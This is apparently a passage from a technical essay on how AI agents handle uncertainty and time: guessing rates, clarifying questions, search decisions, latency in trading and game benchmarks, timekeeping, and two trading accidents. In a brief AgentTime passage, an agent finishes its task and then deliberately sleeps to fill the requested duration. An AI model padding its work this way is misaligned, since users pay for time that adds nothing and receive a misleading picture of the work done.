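Runs that converged early weren't more often correct. On 21 questions, the agent mostly repeated the same answer from run to run and was nearly always wrong. The average similarity on these questions was 0.93, compared with 0.90 on the 62 questions it usually got right, and the difference was not statistically significant. A monitor that treated convergence as a sign of correctness would have approved the answers in both groups.

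Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent, after its third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy. This instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. But accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no added text, so they found no evidence that committing helped.

Their measure can't show that a commitment was premature, because an agent that has already found the decisive document loses nothing by settling early.

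Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. With only three partial runs of a question, a monitor could predict fairly well whether that question's runs would vary a lot, though this requires three runs instead of one. Agreement is less reliable because every run may lack the same fact.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October, the rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

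The rate covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly. On 59% of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, which doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the second, with a rate of 4%, gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38. The two models know the same amount, but a user of the first will get almost 15 times as many wrong answers (59 / 4).

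The rate can understate how often a model guesses, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. A model that declined every question would also have a perfect rate of zero. Comparisons between models should therefore include accuracy as well, which falls when a model declines questions it could have answered.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed this often even at maximum reasoning effort. The figures don't show whether they would guess more or less at low effort. The large differences between companies suggest that how a developer trains a model to handle its own ignorance matters more than how long the model thinks, although the models also differ in many other ways.

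### Teaching a model to ask

The cheapest remedy is to instruct the model to wait until it has all the information. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this in *Found in Conversation* with five small open models and Laban and colleagues' split arithmetic problems. They also tried having the model assess whether it was ready before each reply, and having either a separate model or a second pass by the same model block premature answers. None of the four methods helped much, and some made the results worse. Larger models may follow such instructions better, so developers should test a prompt before paying for training.

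Chen and colleagues then trained the models in two stages. In the first, they showed each model example conversations in which the assistant did not answer until the last detail arrived. Early in a conversation, when little was clear, the assistant said that it needed more information. Later it asked for a particular detail. Another model checked each of these requests and kept it only if the detail was missing and necessary.

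This first stage raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on split problems from 44.7% to 55.6%, but models trained this way tended to withhold answers too often. The second stage therefore used two copies of the same model. One received the whole problem in a single message, the other received it over a conversation, and training adjusted the second copy until its final answers resembled the first's. Llama's accuracy rose to 71.7%, about the same as its original score when it received everything at once. The largest model, Phi-4, improved from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% when it received the problem in a single message.

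These results are better evidence for waiting than the comparison of early and late first answers, because the researchers changed the models' behaviour and then measured the effect. The results still don't isolate the benefit of asking, since the second stage also taught the models to use information scattered across several messages.

Training a model to ask questions could make it ask them even when it already has all the information it needs. Chen and colleagues checked the models' accuracy on complete problems, where asking a question instead of answering would count as a failure. The four larger models' accuracy changed by at most 4.4 percentage points, so they can't have asked many needless questions. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 7.6 points on one version of the complete problems.

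The conversations didn't become longer either, averaging about 5.3 turns before and after training. Most of the models wrote between 17% and 33% less text, because a short question replaced a long wrong answer. But the simulated user needed those turns anyway to reveal all the facts. A real user might have accepted the first answer and left, in which case a question adds a turn. The simulated user also always knew the missing detail, whereas a patient may not know which illnesses run in the family.

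Asking a fixed number of questions needs no training, but it ignores what the user has already said. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) states that ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, always asks one round of clarifying questions first. This is reasonable before a search that takes many minutes, because a misunderstanding would waste the whole search. When an answer takes only ten seconds, replying to the questions could take the user longer than correcting a mistake.

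### Deciding whether to look further

An agent can also spend too long gathering information. In Tack and colleagues' software tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 72% of problems when it got the full request at once and none when the user kept changing the request. It often used all 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn. Fewer than four of those calls edited or ran code, and the rest looked through files.

Ding and colleagues wanted a model to look further only when it was worth the price. They express the price as a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. If a look-up leaves 60% of the reward, a correct answer afterwards earns 0.6 instead of 1. The agent should look something up when

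chance of being right after the look-up × fraction of the reward left ≥ chance of being right without it

This is a value-of-information calculation for a single look-up. The test used questions about obscure facts and a small model, Qwen3-8B, that could search for documents once before answering. The model got 22.6% of the questions right from memory and 57.8% when it always searched. For an average question, a search was therefore worthwhile if more than about 39% of the reward remained afterwards (0.226 / 0.578). For a question that the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly from memory, more than about 87% would have to remain (0.5 / 0.578).

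The rule works only if the model's estimate of its own chances is accurate, and Qwen's was very poor. Ding and colleagues' method, Calibrate-Then-Act, corrects the estimate before the model uses it:

1. The model states how confident it is that it can answer from memory.

2. A simple statistical formula converts this into a more realistic probability, based on how often the model was right at each level of confidence on earlier questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

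3. The software puts the corrected probability and the price of searching into the prompt.

4. The model reasons about whether to search or answer.

Ding and colleagues tested a model on a simple game in which a prize lay in one of three boxes. The model could guess at once or check a box first, but each check reduced the prize. It should guess if its chance of being right exceeds the fraction of the prize that would be left after a check, because guessing then earns more on average than even a check that finds the prize. When the researchers gave the model the probability for each box, it followed the strategy they had calculated as best in 94% of games, up from 23%.

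The gain on factual questions was small, with average reward rising from 0.283 to 0.293 and accuracy from 50.1% to 51.2%. The model searched slightly more often, on 65% of questions instead of 61%, but the method moved searches to questions where they carried a smaller penalty or were more useful.

With its reasoning switched off, the same model searched on 98% of questions and got 61.9% right, the highest accuracy of all. Its reward was only 0.244 because the test penalized searching heavily. In a product where a search takes half a second and costs almost nothing, the developer should probably let the model search nearly every time, and have it weigh whether to search only when a source is slow, expensive, or likely to try the user's patience.

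A developer can apply the same rule to clarifying questions. The developer must account for users who don't know the answer to the question when estimating the chance of being right after asking, and must count users who leave when asked as part of the downside.

### Scoring "I don't know yet"

Developers use test scores to choose between models, prompts and settings, so a test that rewards guessing will tend to produce systems that guess. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Two models that each answered 60 questions correctly would tie at 60, even if one gave 24 wrong answers and the other 2. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, they would score 36 and 58.

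The deduction for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know yet" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). This is Chow's rule for refusing a case, written as a test score. With a deduction of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and the threshold rises to 75% with a deduction of 3 and 90% with a deduction of 9.

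A conversation also needs a charge for each question. Otherwise a system can get the best score by questioning everybody. Suppose 60 requests out of 100 are complete, and the system gets 90% of those right whether it asks or not. The other 40 lack a detail. On these, it gets 40% right if it answers at once and 90% right if it asks first. A wrong answer loses 3 points. The selective system in this table asks about 32 of the 40 incomplete requests and, by mistake, 6 of the complete ones:

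| Policy | Needless questions | Correct answers | Score if a question costs 0.1 | Score if a question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 70 | −20 | −20 |
| Always ask | 60 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Ask selectively | 6 | 86 | 40 | 25 |

Always asking is best when the penalty for each question is small, because the selective system misses eight incomplete requests and gets many of them wrong. Selective asking becomes better once the penalty exceeds about a quarter of a point per question. But a test that marked only the first reply would give 70 points to the system that never asks and none to the one that always asks. Such a test can lead a developer to remove behaviour that users need. A test that forbids questions, as one study of medical triage did, can have the same effect.

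Training on a score that penalizes gathering information does change an agent's behavior. In another of Ding and colleagues' tests, an agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could check the format one feature at a time or just run its code to see if it worked. Both options lowered the score. Training on this score reduced the number of checks from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, while accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.7%.

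The trained agent still checked at least one feature before running any code, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. Training on the score had made it check less, but it had not learned to adapt to the size of the penalties. When Ding and colleagues also gave it the probability of each format during training, it began to adapt. The number of checks fell to 1.98 and the reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268, though accuracy slipped to 99.1%.

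Long conversations are harder to train on because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a single score at the end gives little indication of which turn mattered. If a system asks four questions and then answers correctly, the score doesn't show whether the third question was necessary. A developer can find out by deleting that question and its answer, rerunning the final step and checking whether the result changes. Repeating this over many conversations gives an estimate of how many questions are needless, which the developer needs before deciding how much to penalize them.

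## Agents that must act while the situation changes

A clarifying question works well when the facts stay the same until the user replies. But share prices, traffic and rival players keep moving while an agent waits or thinks, so a decision that was right when the agent started thinking may be wrong by the time it takes effect.

### Judging an action by the moment it lands

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, build this into the way they score an agent. On a mathematics problem, the score depends only on the answer, however long the agent took. In a changing environment, they define the agent's total reward as

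*r* = Σ *R*(*a*(*t* + Δ) | *E*(*t* + Δ))

The agent observes its environment at time *t* and takes Δ to decide, so its action *a* happens at *t* + Δ. *R* is the value of that action given *E*(*t* + Δ), the environment's state at that time. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and Δ can differ from one to the next.

Suppose an agent sees shares on sale for $100.00 and correctly works out that they are worth $100.30. Other buyers are pushing the price up by 10 cents a second. If the agent buys after one second, it gains 20 cents a share. After three seconds it gains nothing, and after five it loses 20 cents, although its reasoning was equally good each time.

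In the triage example, delay reduced the value of a decision. Here it can also change which decision is best, because after five seconds the agent should not buy at all. The agent therefore has to predict what the state will be when its action takes effect, which requires a good estimate of its own Δ. A simpler protection is to attach a condition to the action. For example, an order to buy only at $100.20 or less does nothing if it arrives late, instead of losing money.

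### Thinking time and tool time

An agent that uses tools controls only part of its delay. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, divide the total time for a task into two sums over the agent's steps:

total time = Σ generation time + Σ tool time

Generation time is what the model spends writing tokens, and tool time is what it spends waiting for searches, programs or other software.

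The balance between writing time and tool time affects whether a small, fast model or a large, slow one does better. If the small model writes for 2 seconds per step, the large one writes for 6, and both have ten minutes, then with tools that respond instantly the small model can take 300 steps and the large one 100. If every tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model completes 11 steps and the large one 10, so the large model needs only slightly better judgment to do better overall.

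Ma and colleagues found this reversal in text adventure games, where they could set the delay added to each action. They compared six Qwen3 models on the same hardware. In one game with no added delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat the 14-billion and 32-billion versions. With a delay of about 50 seconds per action, the 32-billion model did best in all four games. The three smallest models lost to larger ones at every delay, because extra steps couldn't make up for their poor choices.

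Waiting for tools also limits how much time a developer can save by shortening the model's reasoning. If a step takes 6 seconds of writing and 50 seconds of waiting, halving the writing saves only about 5% of the time, far less than a faster tool would save.

### Speed against quality in a trading simulation

Kang and colleagues measured the tradeoff between speed and quality with HFTBench, a simulation of high-frequency trading, where software competes for price differences that last only moments. The simulation replays second-by-second market data, and each agent decides whether to trade when the gap between a share's buying and selling prices exceeds 2%. The simulated exchange ranks the agents by response time and gives faster ones better prices, an advantage that shrinks linearly as delay grows.

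They made their models faster by compressing them. The original models calculate with 16 bits per number. Using 8 bits is faster and almost harmless, while 4 bits is faster still but can badly damage a model. Kang and colleagues ran each layer at 4 bits, measured how much its output changed, and then used 4 bits only for the layers that changed least. The rest stayed at 8 bits. These are the results for models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters:

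| Parameters | Compression | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | None | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | All layers at 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 20% of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 40% of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 14 billion | 60% of layers at 4 bits | 558 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion | None | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | All layers at 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |
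| 7 billion | 10% of layers at 4 bits | 386 ms | −7.3% |

The larger model earned most at an intermediate speed. At 558 ms, compression had degraded it so much that it earned nothing. The smaller model made bad trades and lost money at every speed, and its faster versions lost more. When both models took about 620 ms, the larger one earned 12.9% despite heavy compression, while the smaller one lost 3.3%.

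Each gain in speed came from compression, so most rows differ in quality as well as speed. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because moving from 16 to 8 bits does little damage to quality. That change saved about 500 ms and raised the return by 5.9 percentage points, or about 1.2 points per 100 ms. At that rate, the next 88 ms would have added about one point, but the return rose by 3.4. Some of that gain was probably due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter model also lost less at 386 ms than at 394 ms, despite heavier compression, and an 8 ms difference is too small to explain a gap of nearly six points.

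The experiment covered only two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day, August 5, 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world. Kang and colleagues reported the best compression setting for each model, which favours settings that happened to do well that day. The straight-line price rule is a simplification, because in a real market the fastest trader may take the whole opportunity. A return of 26.5% in a day suggests that profits were easier to make in the simulated market than in a real one.

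The speeds are also unrealistic, since real high-frequency traders compete over microseconds and 713 ms is 713,000 microseconds. HFTBench is reasonable evidence that the fastest version of a model can be a bad choice, but a trading firm can't use it to set a target response time. It also provides little evidence about how long a model should reason, because Kang and colleagues varied the compression and not the amount of reasoning.

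The best balance was different in the fighting video game Street Fighter. A 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 ms earned the highest rating, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model at 354 ms. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was the fastest of the leading entries, at 142 ms, but played badly. Its extra speed didn't help, because each move takes about 200 ms and the game can't process another one sooner.

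Too much compression hurt performance here as well. The 3-billion-parameter model won 72.5% of matches against an uncompressed copy of itself at a latency of 222 ms, 80% at 200 ms and 12.5% at 178 ms. With 40 matches per pairing, the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three matches and could easily be chance, but the drop at 178 ms is too large to be chance.

A designer should find out how often the environment can accept an action before trying to make an agent faster. A warehouse robot that receives a new instruction every two seconds won't act any sooner if its model answers in half a second, so the designer can use a better model or let the current one think for longer.

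### A fast model and a slow model together

Choosing one speed for the whole system forces a compromise. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether running two models at once could avoid it. The researchers built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that advance on a fixed schedule whether or not the agent has chosen a move. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it avoids walls and its own growing body while collecting food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it prepares meals with a partner who acts independently.

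If the agent has no move ready, the game applies a default action. In Freeway and Snake, the agent continues in the same direction, and in Overcooked it stands still. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on the hardware. Under the greatest time pressure, the game advanced once for every 4,000 tokens the model could have written, and under the least, once for every 32,000.

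Wen and colleagues compared two ordinary designs, scoring each from 0 to 1. The fast agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new move at every step. Its average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a series of moves. It scored 0.92 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 when time was shortest.

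In one game of Snake, the fast agent went for the nearest food, trapped itself and collided three moves later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but it was analysing the board from two moves earlier. The default action kept the snake moving while the agent planned, so the finished plan no longer matched the snake's position.

The two-model design, AgileThinker, runs a slow planning thread and a fast reactive thread in parallel. Suppose a step of Snake lasts as long as it takes to write 8,000 tokens, and the designer reserves the last 2,000 for the fast model. The step then goes as follows:

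1. The slow model receives a snapshot of the board and starts to reason about a series of moves. It can continue into later steps without interruption.

2. When 2,000 tokens' worth of time remains, the fast model receives the current board and everything the slow model has written so far, even if the reasoning is unfinished.

3. The fast model chooses one move before the step ends. It can use the slow model's warning about a trap while correcting for how far the snake has travelled since the snapshot.

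4. The game advances. The slow model is still reasoning about the old board, but much of its long-term advice remains useful, and the fast model repeats its part with the new board.

AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder, and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time available shrank. The other designs' scores fell much more.

The gain depends on how the designer divides the time. With only 500 tokens, the fast model couldn't use the plan and choose a sensible move. With far more than it needed, it started too early, had less of the plan to work from and then sat idle. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games, close to the most the fast model would naturally use. A designer can estimate the best allowance by running the fast model without a limit and recording how many tokens it writes.

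Wen and colleagues used budget forcing to cut off R1, the slow model, so that it answered within each step. It scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3, because it usually failed to produce a usable move when interrupted. Having R1 write a small program to play the game worked better than having it choose moves directly in Freeway, where a simple procedure is enough, but worse in the other two games.

They also ran the games against a real clock, with these scores:

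| Design | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow model only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each step in this test lasted six minutes. At 100 tokens a second, the speed used in earlier examples, 8,000 tokens would take 80 seconds. The results therefore support the design for slow-moving situations, but a car would need much faster models. AgileThinker also uses more computation than either model alone, so part of its advantage comes from that extra computation.

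A developer needs access to the slow model's reasoning as it is generated. Wen and colleagues ran their main tests on DeepSeek models partly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't provide full reasoning traces. Voice products that talk while a second model reasons have a similar structure. A voice model can fill the wait with harmless conversation, but an agent's position in a game or a market changes even when it does nothing.

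### Where reasoning helps a trading agent

In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) studied trading at a pace slow enough for a language model to take part. Their agents, built on frontier models, worked in a real-time market simulator and received tenders, which are offers to trade a block of shares at a set price. Each agent had to choose which tenders to accept and then unwind the resulting position by trading in the market until it no longer held the shares. The researchers varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved.

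More reasoning helped the agents choose tenders and improved some of the trading that followed. But it also took time, so agents tried to accept tenders that had already expired and were left with shares they had failed to sell. The right amount of reasoning depended on how fast the market moved, so a setting that works on a quiet morning may be too slow after important news.

Cheng and colleagues compared the agents with a conventional trading program with fixed rules. The agents became competitive with it when they had to judge only the tenders, while ordinary software did the routine calculations beforehand and handled the unwinding.

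To see why this division helps, suppose a tender stays open for 30 seconds. An agent spends 10 seconds calculating its break-even price, 12 seconds judging the offer and 15 seconds planning how to sell the shares. It tries to accept after 37 seconds, when the tender has expired. If software has already calculated the price and another program will handle the sales, the agent can spend the same 12 seconds judging the offer and accept in time.

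Unwinding probably benefits even more, because it consists of many small, similar decisions. An agent that reasons for five seconds before each of 20 sales adds 100 seconds during which the price can move against it. With a simple rule, it can make each sale almost instantly. But fixed code won't detect an unusual situation unless someone has planned for it, and fast code that nobody stopped in time has caused trading accidents.

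Being competitive with a conventional program is a modest result, because a firm whose task fits fixed rules has little reason to replace them with a language model that does about as well. The case for an agent is stronger when the decision depends on something hard to write as a rule, such as the meaning of a company announcement.

### Negotiating against a clock

An agent can't plan for when its action will take effect unless it knows how much time is passing. A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its context. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer. Each pair had four, five or six minutes to agree on terms such as salary, bonus and holidays, and each message used up time at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech.

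Agents using GPT-5.1's chat model reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start. When every message also included the number of seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 32%. The offers were about equally good, but agents were much more willing to accept them when they received the time updates.

The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of messages, even one as low as five. Five messages of typical length take about three minutes to speak, so the longer time limits left enough time for a deal. The agents could negotiate but failed to use the time limit to judge when to settle.

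Telling the agents at every turn to act with urgency, without giving the time left, produced even more deals than a countdown did. But a constant instruction to hurry could also make agents decide too early, and the percentage of deals doesn't show whether they accepted poor offers that they had time to improve.

In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues either repeated the original time limit at each turn or told the agents to estimate the remaining time themselves, with a new comparison group for each test. Repeating the limit raised GPT-5.1's rate only slightly, from 2.3% to 6.7%. Estimating the time raised it from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it achieved with a countdown. The same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate, from 16.3% to 14.3%, while a countdown raised it to 35.3%. Developers therefore have to test these signals on the model their product will use.

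Reasoning can also use up the time an agent needs to act. With reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message and ran out of time after very few turns. It reached no deals without a countdown, and a deal in 3% of negotiations with one.

Training can improve this somewhat. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of zero for any answer that missed its deadline, and gave it a tool for checking the time. They then tested models on AIME mathematics problems with 75% of their usual time. The trained model finished 53% of the problems on time, compared with 30% for the original and 33% for GPT-5.1. Its accuracy rose less, from 27% to 33%, because some of its on-time answers were wrong.

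### Information that has gone stale

Agents also need to account for how much time has passed when deciding whether to trust information they looked up earlier. A share price may be out of date within seconds, but the radius of the Earth doesn't need to be checked again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a set of more than 1,800 conversations across 76 scenarios. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from earlier information or by using a tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different lengths of time before the last question, and asked people which response they would prefer.

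The researchers kept the cases on which people clearly agreed and tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The score gave equal weight to cases where people wanted a new check and cases where they didn't, so random guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% even with a timestamp on every message.

Most models responded to the timestamps by using tools more often in both kinds of case. They became more cautious overall, but barely better at telling fresh information from stale. They also made more tool calls in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a rough measure of age. That measure would mislead an agent whose user takes a long break between two messages. Cheng and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of them.

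A short reminder that time was passing had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in the small open models tested. TicToc measures how well models agree with people's judgment rather than whether the old information had become wrong, so a high score would not guarantee correct answers.

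For important data, a developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by giving each kind of information an expiry time. Suppose using stale information does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary check. The agent should then check again once the chance that the information has changed exceeds 2%. A restaurant booking with a 1% chance of changing each minute would expire after about two minutes, and a share price with a 1% chance of moving significantly each second would expire after about two seconds. The software can enforce these limits however long the conversation is. *ChronoState* (2026) explores another approach, giving the model the elapsed time as a number outside the visible prompt.

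### Working for a set time

Newer agents can keep time much better, but they differ widely. In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to work on tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The 222 tasks included science questions, programming, office work and research. Every agent could check a clock. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration:

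| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When the request was 16 times longer, Fable worked only about twice as long on the same task, while Astra worked 12 times as long. Running each model in the other's software barely changed these results, so most of the difference came from the models themselves.

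The agents were told to fill the time, so finishing early counted as a failure even though it would have met a deadline. If early runs counted as successes, Fable would have met 59% of the limits, Sol 52% and Astra 66%, which makes the three look far more alike. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents might behave differently if given a deadline.

An agent that ends on time may also have used the time poorly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it seemed to finish the task and then deliberately slept. In another 74 it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The longest run scored the same as the shortest on nearly two-thirds of the tasks and higher on only about a quarter. A user who asks for an hour of work may therefore pay for an hour and get no better result than a shorter run would have given.

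Sol and Astra were worse at predicting how long a task would take than at following a stated duration, while Fable did poorly at both. All three agents usually overestimated the time, and their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. If an agent has to finish an analysis before a market closes and expects the work to take three times as long as it will, it may give a hasty answer when there was time for a careful one. A developer can correct a consistent error of this kind by comparing forecasts with the times of past runs.

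Agents judged elapsed time much better after a run had finished, provided they could see timestamps and other clues. Sol's estimates of how long its own runs had taken were typically within about 7% of the true time. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of more than five, and the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6. The agents seem to have read the time from their records rather than sensed it. Agents should therefore have timestamps on their messages and tool results, even though TicToc shows that older models often failed to use them.

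Access to a clock may not help a model while it is in the middle of a long thought. In one run on a hard question, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. When a deadline matters, separate software has to keep the time and interrupt the agent. The agent should also work as an anytime algorithm, with a usable answer ready whenever the software stops it.

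## Trading accidents and the rules that slow markets down

Stock exchanges and brokers already use separate software to interrupt programs that act too fast. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show why. The programs involved followed simple fixed rules, so more time to reason would not have helped them. They traded too quickly for people to notice and correct the problem.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

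On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then largely recovered, all within about 40 minutes. That September, the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the report's account and adds an analysis of the trading records.

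At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the joint report, the company had made a sale this large before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

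Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who resell within seconds and avoid large holdings. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

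The program sold faster as these resales raised trading volume. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts around until volume reached 60,000 a minute, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers wanted to hold the contracts.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that short-term traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, enough to reach that maximum in little more than two minutes. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

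At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program was still running, and it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than before the pause, but buyers had returned, and prices kept rising.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, partly because customers had left orders to sell automatically if a price dropped to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

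The high-frequency traders' software doesn't seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that it traded in response to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the sell program caused. US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

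Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had turned it on.

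In July 2012 Knight added a new feature to SMARS and reused the old Power Peg switch to activate it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Knight still had time to find the mistake. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, its system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

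When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the reused switch, so those servers started Power Peg too.

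This repair was a premature action. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, but it would have stopped the losses and given staff time to find the cause. Knight's unwanted positions were growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff had to work that out during the emergency.

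Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The screen that staff used to monitor risk gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

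Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC.

### Why firms race

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $100.00 when public news raises their value to $100.30. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and its rivals try to buy at the old price. If a rival's message arrives first, the rival gains 30 cents a share at the firm's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

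Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of the exchange causes the race for speed. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one firm's message is processed first and that firm profits.

A small example shows why firms can't easily stop. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in such gains, and faster equipment costs $3 million a year. Firms of equal speed share the gains, while a faster firm takes everything. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of dollars:

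| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 7 |
| **A buys speed** | A 7, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

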